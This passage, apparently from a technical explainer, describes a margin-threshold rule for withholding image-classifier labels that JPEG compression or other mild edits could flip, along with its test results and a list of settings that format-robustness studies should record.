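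The third option is to withhold the label when the margin is small. Kalita and Singh offer a way to choose the threshold without knowing any correct labels. They take 1,000 ordinary pictures and apply six mild changes to each: a rotation of 2 degrees, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. For each picture they use their √2 rule to find the largest margin that any of these changes could overturn:

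R = √2 × (largest shift in the raw scores)

They sort the 1,000 values and use the 951st smallest as the threshold. The program accepts a new picture's label only if its margin is above the threshold. If the new pictures resemble the first 1,000, the program has at most a 5% chance of accepting a label that one of the six changes would flip.

The guarantee held in all 84 test runs with small pictures, by a wide margin. Only 0.02% of pictures had an accepted label that flipped. Accepted labels were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. But the program accepted only 23.2% of labels, ranging from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10, another set of small photos. The rule is strict because it allows for the worst of six changes and assumes that each shift goes in the most harmful direction.

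The rule needs only one pass per new picture. Applying all six changes to every new picture takes seven passes and made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

JPEG was the most disruptive of the six changes on CIFAR-10. Saving at quality 75 changed an average of 21.7% of four convolutional networks' predicted labels on CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel pictures, 5.1% on STL-10's 96 by 96 pictures and 3.2% on 150 by 150 scene photos. The software enlarged every picture to 224 by 224 before classifying it, so the compression errors didn't average out as they do when a phone photo is shrunk.

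A team could adapt the rule to file formats by replacing the six changes with the codecs and quality settings it expects. The threshold would probably fall without the rotation and blur, so the program could accept more labels. But if a photo's JPEG is just above the threshold and its WebP just below, only the JPEG gets a label. For a shop, that may be better than two contradictory labels. A filter for banned pictures still needs a way to handle the uncertain ones, such as sending them to a person.

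### What to record and report

Besides a standard JPEG quality, Feng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks fix and report the input resolution and the precision of the network's numbers. They also suggest giving confidence intervals, treating models whose intervals overlap substantially as tied, and comparing models with hidden internals separately. For studies of file formats, a useful record would contain:

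- the codec, encoder version, quality setting and colour subsampling of every file, and whether the pictures had been through a lossy encoder before;
- the decoder and its version, the resizing library and filter, and how the software handles rotation tags, colour profiles and transparency;
- whether compression came before or after resizing and cropping;
- the exact model version and the precision of its numbers;
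- the disagreement rate for each pair of versions, with the numbers of photos lost and gained, overall and by class;
- the number of independent photos and a confidence interval (30 changed labels out of 1,000 give 3%, plus or minus about 1 point);
- the disagreement rate when the same file goes through the same model twice.

A deployed service can automatically log the margin with each label and a hash of the pixel values that enter the network. Engineers can then check whether two conflicting labels came from different pixels and how close each decision was.
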